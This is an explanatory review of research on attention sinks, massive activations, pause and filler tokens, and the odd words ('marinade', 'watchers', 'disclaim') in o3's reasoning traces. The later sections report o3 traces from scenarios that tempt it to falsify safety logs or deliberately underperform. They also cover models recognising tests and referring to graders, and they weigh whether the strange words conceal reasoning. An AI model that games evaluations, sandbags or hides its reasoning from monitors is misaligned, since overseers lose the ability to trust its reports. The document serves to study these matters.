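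Barbero and colleagues' account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. In their models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent with training texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found similar shares of sinks, between 42% and 46%, for maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of earlier text, the share fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when making local predictions. The two results may be compatible, since the models differed greatly in size and only Barbero and colleagues tested texts as short as 128 tokens.

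### Very large vectors at the sink

The internal vectors at sink positions often contain a few enormous components. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four such values among about 40,000 in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These values occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

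When the researchers set these four values to zero, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. Replacing the four values with their averages over other texts hardly changed perplexity or accuracy. It took both tests to show that the values are necessary but carry almost no information about the particular text.

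Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Large values set to zero | Large values set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
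| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Substituting averages is harmless in every row, but the effect of substituting zeros ranges from negligible to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse, so a result from Llama may not hold for Gemma.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how the large values arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction $s$. A feed-forward layer then adds to a few components an amount of roughly

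$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised vector and $\lambda$ is a very large constant for that component. Because of the square, a vector with ten times as much of $s$ gets an addition a hundred times as large. The next normalisation divides by the vector's length, which shrinks everything except the large components. As a result, different first tokens end up with almost identical vectors.

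In the seven models examined, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced the large values when placed first. An opaque token tested at the start of a prompt may therefore seem to have no content because the model has overwritten most of it, so it is safer to put other text before the token. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, so failing to produce large values might be another sign that a token is under-trained.

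Other recent papers agree that the change is sudden but differ on its cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the large values to one layer, after which the vector's direction barely changes. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single component of the input to the feed-forward layer triggers the large values, and argues that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports that large vectors arise in different ways at the first position and at later ones.

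Researchers also disagree about whether sinks depend on the large values. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) observes that both appear around layer 2 in Llama-2-7B and infers that the large vectors trigger the sink. The training experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues are stronger evidence, and they suggest that sinks can form without such large values. Extra normalisation cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and in one version to 92, while the share of heads with sinks stayed above 40%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) identifies three components that together produce the sink in GPT-2, yet models lacking any one of them still form sinks. Training seems to produce a sink through one mechanism or another whenever softmax attention needs one.

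### Pause and filler tokens

Some tokens without meaning do pass on information. Developers add pause tokens to the vocabulary to give a model extra positions before it answers. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) explains that training ignores the model's predictions at these positions until the last pause. Filler tokens are ordinary tokens, such as dots or a counting sequence, that serve the same purpose.

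The extra positions can help because each one passes through all the model's layers. This lets the model do more calculations in parallel but, unlike written reasoning, doesn't let it do more steps in sequence. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that adding pause tokens enlarges the set of functions a model with a fixed number of layers can compute. In the paper's experiments, a two-layer model with pause tokens learned to tell whether a sequence has an odd number of ones, but seemed unable to learn this without them.

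Early tests of filler in commercial models found no benefit. More recently, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, added filler between a question and its answer and didn't let the models write out any reasoning:

| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
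| Recall one number and add to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 35% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet gave similar gains. Scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse on the task with one recalled number, so the filler needs to be non-disruptive. Filler before the question didn't help, as we'd expect, because those positions can't attend to a later question.

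Brauer and colleagues used a form of resampling to test whether the filler positions hold the model's intermediate work. They took 500 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died. They copied the stored attention vectors at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the second run's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

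When a question required two facts, the model processed them at different dots. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying every position, and the other 41 had little influence. The model stores intermediate results at the dots' positions, even though the dots have no relevant meaning of their own.

The benefit is not general. *Think Fast* (2026) gave frontier models between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens and found almost no effect on accuracy across several benchmarks, although repeating the question once helped some models slightly. The results could differ because Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with clear intermediate values, or because they included filler in their worked examples.

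The choice of token can matter too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions from adding tokens such as full stops and line breaks. But adding more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in three of the four models. Developers normally use padding to fill unused space and have the model ignore it, so these models may never have learned to process it as text.

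Sinks and filler can look the same in simple tests, because deleting either can hurt the model's performance, while swapping it for another meaningless token often does not. Replacing their internal vectors tells them apart. The large values at a sink can be set to their averages without hurting performance, while replacing filler vectors with those from another question's filler pushes the model towards that question's answer. An opaque token can therefore receive most of the attention without passing on any information, or affect the output even if its embedding contains nothing relevant.

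## Working out strange words in reasoning traces

A model can store intermediate results in a row of dots even though the dots mean nothing. In its reasoning traces, OpenAI's o3 uses some words oddly, including "disclaim", "overshadow", "marinade", "vantage" and "watchers". These words might also hold intermediate results, or they might have acquired new meanings or have no function.

Most of the methods described so far can't be used here, because OpenAI hasn't released o3's weights. There is no open substitute, since the researchers who documented these strange words did not find them in gpt-oss-120b. The words with unusually long embeddings in the gpt-oss models, such as " accordingly", are different. The evidence comes from published traces, word counts, a few experiments with prompts, and studies of other models.

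### How often the words occur

Some odd uses of words are easy to follow. When o3 writes that one instruction "overshadows" another because developers outrank users, it clearly means "overrides". Others are much harder to follow, such as "But vantage illusions parted", which o3 wrote after a sensible remark about a molecule's geometry while working on a chemistry problem. Some traces repeat a few such words ten times or more before the reasoning resumes.

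*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in normal human text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its traces on tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. "Overshadow" is up to about 60,000 times as frequent as in web text.

These ratios are so large partly because the words are normally rare. If "marinade" makes up one in a million words of ordinary text, a ratio of 8,344 means it makes up about one in 120 words of o3's reasoning. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of ordinary text cannot have a ratio above 1,000. Ranking words by ratio will therefore find rare words like "marinade" easily, but it can miss a common word that o3 uses in a new way.

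The form of the word being counted also matters. In OpenAI's vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, " overshadow" is a single token (183,289), while " overshadows" splits into three tokens, none of which is " overshadow". Training could change how o3 uses one form without changing how it uses the other.

### Four explanations and their predictions

o3 learned to reason through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. 1a3orn lists six ways this could produce strange language. They include deliberate concealment, but "marinade" is slightly more common on science questions than on tests where o3 might expect someone to read its reasoning, so that explanation has little support. Four broader accounts cover most of the debate about what the words do.

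One explanation is that the words have drifted to new, stable meanings. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) argues this for "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". A related explanation is that the strange text is shorthand, like private notes that only their writer understands.

Another possibility is that the words are filler that helps the model compute. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) recounts that filler can replace written reasoning on one artificial task with little loss. 1a3orn suggests that a block of nonsense might instead help by pushing a failed approach out of the recent context, making it easier for the model to try something new. In one trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes that it is going insane, and then reconsiders the task. This fits the idea but is only one example.

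The last account is that the words are by-products with no role. 1a3orn compares them to the lucky socks of an athlete who once won while wearing them. A common form of RL shows how this could happen. It samples several traces for each problem and gives trace $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\mathrm{sd}(r)$ its standard deviation. Every token in the trace gets the same weight, whether or not it helped. Suppose four of eight traces are correct, so correct ones have a weight of 1 and wrong ones −1. If "marinade" occurs once in each of three correct traces and one wrong one, its total weight is +2, and training makes it more likely. Over many problems these accidents should cancel out, unless something else links the word to success. For example, the word might tend to appear late in long traces, and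 long traces might solve more problems.

The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Context | Position | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New meaning | one plain word fits most uses | where the grammar needs that word | hurts, but the plain word repairs it |
| Shorthand | a longer phrase fits | more common as the trace gets longer | hurts, but writing the phrase out repairs it |
| Useful filler | unrelated to the topic | in blocks, near hard steps or dead ends | hurts, but other filler works as well |
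| By-product | unrelated to the topic | wherever it happened to occur in successful traces | little or no effect |

The predictions about removing the words are less distinct than the table suggests. In a discussion of 1a3orn's post, Arun Jose (Jozdien) proposed that the words have no part in the reasoning but have become slightly useful anyway, perhaps because each one gives the model another pass through its layers. He expected removing them to hurt performance a little. He also pointed out that removing them gives the model text unlike its own, which could hurt performance even if the words did nothing.

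### Classifying words by context

The best evidence for new meanings comes from checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3's traces in five test scenarios, such as one that tempts the model to falsify safety logs. They classified each use of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by whether it referred to something inside the scenario's story, such as an auditor at the fictional company, or something outside it, such as a program that grades o3's answers. The words were rare early in RL. As training continued, they became more common, and a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the story.

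The measurements show a change in what the words refer to, but their meanings may have changed less. "Watchers" can describe anyone who watches, so o3 may use the word in its usual sense while thinking about graders more often. "Aggregator" is stronger evidence of a new meaning, since an ordinary reader wouldn't take it to mean a grader. All five scenarios involve oversight or a temptation to cheat, so classifying the same words in chemistry or programming traces would show whether the new use extends further.

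"Autop" is not an English word. One of the researchers reran the word counts and found that its frequency rose from almost nothing during the same stage of training. o3 uses it for various things connected with testing, including "autop-run" for what seems to be a test script. The researcher therefore thought it was general shorthand rather than the name of a particular OpenAI grader, a possibility a reader had raised. The shorthand may derive from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically, but this is a guess, and classifying "autop" as general shorthand depends on a few quoted examples.

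"Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, seems to have broadened in meaning in a similar way. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to organisations such as Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use the name for almost anything related to safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It used the word in various ways, generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

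We can try a rough plug-in evaluation of "disclaim" by eye. One trace in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* mentions the possibility that "they purposely disclaim but not actually review". Another contains "They disclaim", followed by a warning that models with high physics scores won't be deployed. "Warn" fits both sentences, although the dictionary meaning is closer to "deny". No replacement makes sense of the long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions". In a fairer test, we would hide the word in randomly chosen sentences and ask several people to pick a replacement from a list.

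Neighbouring words provide evidence too. In one published set of o3 traces, from a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, " marinade" occurs 114 times, 100 of them in the exact phrase "—they parted disclaim marinade". Ordinary words have more varied neighbours, so " marinade" behaves more like one of BPE's leftover fragments, which hardly ever occur outside one longer string. But the 100 uses aren't independent if most of them come from a few repetitive traces, so counting the traces that contain the phrase would be better.

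### Testing what a word responds to

A study of a more familiar word shows how to go beyond reading examples. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, studied "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. They gave a model the start of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, then recorded whether "wait" or a similar word appeared within two sentences. If $H$ is how often it appears after an error and $F$ how often it appears without one, the word's sensitivity is

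$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution.

The same design would work for o3's vocabulary. If "watchers" appears in 60% of traces when the prompt mentions that someone will review the logs, and in 20% when it doesn't, then $d' \approx 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09$, so mentioning review makes the word more common. If "marinade" appears in 30% of both, its $d'$ is zero. OpenAI could run this test without removing anything from a trace, and could replace the mention of review with a hard calculation to test whether difficulty affects how often "marinade" appears.

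### Showing o3 its own words

Outsiders can test the words by putting them into a prompt. One user added phrases such as "marinade disclaim illusions" to a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them. When the user instead added words such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked on them in its reasoning. The user suggested that o3's own odd words work like padding, which shifts the model's internal state slightly without carrying a meaning.

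The published comparison has one reply per prompt, and a second user couldn't clearly reproduce the contrast. With the same "glitch" prompt, o3 mentioned only aiming for a more "glitchy feel". With near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", it made one brief, inaccurate comment about renouncing references. The second user pointed out that o3 had more reason to mention "glitch", because someone might plausibly ask for a glitch-themed puzzle but not a disclaim-themed one.

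Another problem is that users see only summaries of o3's reasoning, so o3 may have commented on the odd words in parts they couldn't see. The first prompt also misspelled "disclaim" as "dislaim", which the tokenizer would have split differently. A proper test would need the complete traces and many sets of control words, matched for rarity and relevance to the puzzle.

Asking o3 what the words mean has been no more successful. One person gave it eight of them and told it to think until it worked out the phrase. o3 counted letters, tried initials and ciphers, and suggested that there was no hidden meaning. It then wrote the same string of 14 odd words 14 times in a row and did not mention that this was the kind of text it had been asked to explain.

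This shows that o3 couldn't explain the words, but it might still use them. A user's message and a model's own reasoning appear in different parts of the context, and the model may treat the same token differently in each. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to do this with the control token that ends its reasoning.

### How training spreads a word

Experiments on open models can show which proposed mechanisms are plausible. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics problems. For each model, they did five RL runs that rewarded only the final answer and five training runs on written solutions. They cut the resulting traces short at several points and had other models guess the answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question.

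For Llama and Gemma, traces from RL were harder to follow than traces from training on written solutions, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when RL has to discover new behaviour. This result is tentative because it covers only three models, and none of them produced anything as strange as o3's loops. Llama's and Gemma's RL traces may have been harder to follow because they left out steps, rather than because they used words in new ways.

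The separate RL runs of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following each other's traces than the runs trained on solutions did. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the runs trained on solutions had all imitated the same ones. But if RL changes each model in its own way, o3 and GPT-5 are unlikely to have arrived at "marinade" and "illusions" independently. Their shared use of these words suggests that GPT-5 inherited them from o3, perhaps by training on its output, so the two models shouldn't count as separate evidence that the words are useful.

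The history of "wait" also suggests that models inherit such words from training before RL. Kou and colleagues examined 18 RL runs that started from models that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. In the open model OLMo-3, the word became common during a stage of training before RL, when its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens. RL then increased it to about 12.7. o3's odd words may likewise have been present at a low rate before RL amplified them. Checking this would require the traces of earlier OpenAI models or the data used to train o3.

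Evidence also suggests that some strange words are by-products of training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes random tokens that interrupt a model's reasoning, are unrelated to the preceding text, and have little effect on what follows. They are still likely to spread, because training rewards successful traces that contain them. Meta described a similar pattern in its code model CWM, where gibberish declined early in RL but could increase later. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, several training setups, especially those with high sampling temperatures, produced both high accuracy and nonsensical tokens.

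Unlike the strange words o3 repeats, the tokens in ZAYA1 are ones the model gave very low probabilities. ZAYA1's developers detect them partly by requiring a probability at least a factor of $e^2$ below what an even spread over the vocabulary would give, which for 200,000 tokens is less than one in 1.4 million. A model can't keep writing the same phrase if it gives the words such low probabilities, so "marinade" must have become a habit in o3 even if it began as an accident. OpenAI hasn't published o3's probabilities, which would show when each word changed from an accident to a habit.

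### Removing or rewriting illegible reasoning

The most direct test is to delete the strange text and see whether the answer gets worse. Jose did this with open reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). According to Sullivan and Koller, removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using them. Rewriting those parts in clearer language reportedly sometimes restored part of the lost performance. That would be evidence that the strange words are shorthand or have new meanings, rather than being pure filler, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning but not the words.

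However, some of the illegible text may have come from badly configured servers. nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jose's main experiment on DeepSeek's R1 with the same code but a different hosting company. The experiment used 100 graduate-level science questions with the answer choices removed, and three attempts at each. GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility:

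| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With about 300 answers from each host, the difference in correct answers could be due to chance, but the difference in wrong answers is about three times its standard error. The model with readable traces was therefore at least as accurate. Of the original host's 60 least legible traces, 42 led to wrong answers.

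Jose accepted that the rerun undermined some of his paper's claims. He still thought the models got some use from the illegible text, and that the results for Qwen models were less likely to depend on the host. The rerun shows only that the gibberish was no better than readable reasoning. It didn't test whether the gibberish was better than no reasoning. Jose had separately drawn 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and accuracy.

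None of this directly tests o3's vocabulary. The unreadable R1 traces look like tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, while o3 reuses the same few words. People outside OpenAI can't edit o3's reasoning and let it continue, so they can't measure what happens when "disclaim" or "marinade" is removed.

Even with access, it would be hard to tell a useless word from a slightly useful one. If removing a word lowered accuracy from 80% to 78%, a simple comparison would need about 6,500 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A small effect also wouldn't show that the word is meaningless. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing words like "wait" lowered RL-trained models' accuracy only slightly, although people understand what "wait" means.

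The study would therefore need several versions of each trace: one with the odd words removed, one with the same number of ordinary words removed, one with a plain replacement for the odd words, and one with unrelated filler of equal length. If only the plain replacement preserved accuracy, the word probably had a meaning. If the unrelated filler also preserved it, the benefit probably came from the extra positions.

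### Unintelligible or only unfamiliar?

By 2026, hardly any of the main participants in the debate thought that o3 had invented a complete language, and people on both sides thought that the long repetitions probably did nothing. They disagreed mainly about the text in between, and about whether o3 was typical.

One side compared o3's reasoning to hastily written notes, full of terms whose meanings had shifted during training. Researchers with access to o3's checkpoints supported this view by releasing a few traces from after the main RL stage but before safety training. These traces contained unusual terms, but repetitions like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the finished model. Safety training seems to have caused most of the repetition, so the repetition is poor evidence of what the words did earlier. Outsiders can't easily check this because so few traces were released.

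The other side replied that even these earlier traces were harder to read than those of any other company's models. nostalgebraist says a typical o3 trace on a science question starts out odd but readable and soon becomes nonsensical, whereas R1's traces are long but fluent. If capable models can do the same work without such vocabulary, the words aren't necessary for good reasoning, though o3 may have come to depend on them.

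Another dispute was over selective quotation. One sceptic suggested that readers were seeing only the strangest trace in every thousand. Others cited the word counts and noted that the original study of o3 had printed randomly selected examples alongside the chosen ones. The sceptic then agreed that the words were very common, but still doubted that the published passages were representative. Both views can be true, because an average rate doesn't show how the words are distributed across traces. An average of one odd word in 120 could mean a few in every trace, or long loops in a small share of traces.

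Some strange text in other models' traces seems to imitate people's rough notes, including their typing errors. In logic puzzles about animals, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning gets longer, and abbreviates "Dog" to "Dg". The abbreviations don't seem to be a new code for saving tokens, because "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 for the same passage in full words. Another model's trace contained a Chinese phrase with one character replaced by another of the same pronunciation, a typical mistake for a person typing Chinese phonetically. These examples support the shorthand account for those models, but nobody has found a human source for "vantage illusions parted".

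Evidence that OpenAI's later models use the odd words is mixed. Excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include "marinade" and "illusions", while two published traces from GPT-5.2 contain none of the odd words. GPT-5 also has habits of its own, such as writing stray quotation marks where a word should be and producing blocks of dots. A reader noticed that nearly every block had exactly 16 dots. That may be just because the vocabulary has a single token for 16 dots, which anyone can check.

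Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, so at least some of them work as ordinary vocabulary. But they were also more common when the reasoning had broken down into loops.

### Different answers for different words

The same trace can contain a word with a clear new use next to one that nobody can interpret, so a single explanation for the whole vocabulary is unlikely to be right:

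| Word | Main evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "watchers" | increasingly refers to graders and overseers outside the story | ordinary meaning, applied more narrowly |
| "autop" | refers to various graders and test scripts | shorthand |
| "Redwood" | refers to many kinds of safety test | a name that has become a general term |
| "overshadow", "disclaim" | "override" and "warn" fit some uses, but nothing fits the loops | new meanings in some uses, by-products in others |
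| "vantage", "illusions" | a few readable uses, many in loops | unclear |
| "marinade" | mostly in one fixed phrase in the set of traces examined | by-product or filler |

The evidence is strongest for "watchers", because Schoen and Nitishinskaya classified uses of the word at several stages of training. For most of the other words, the evidence consists of selected sentences, and "overshadow" and "disclaim" may have other senses that don't appear in the published examples.

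A word's role may also change during training. 1a3orn suggests that a word could first appear by accident, spread because it happens to interrupt unproductive reasoning, and later acquire a meaning. In that case, removing "disclaim" from an early checkpoint might make no difference, while removing it from the finished model would.
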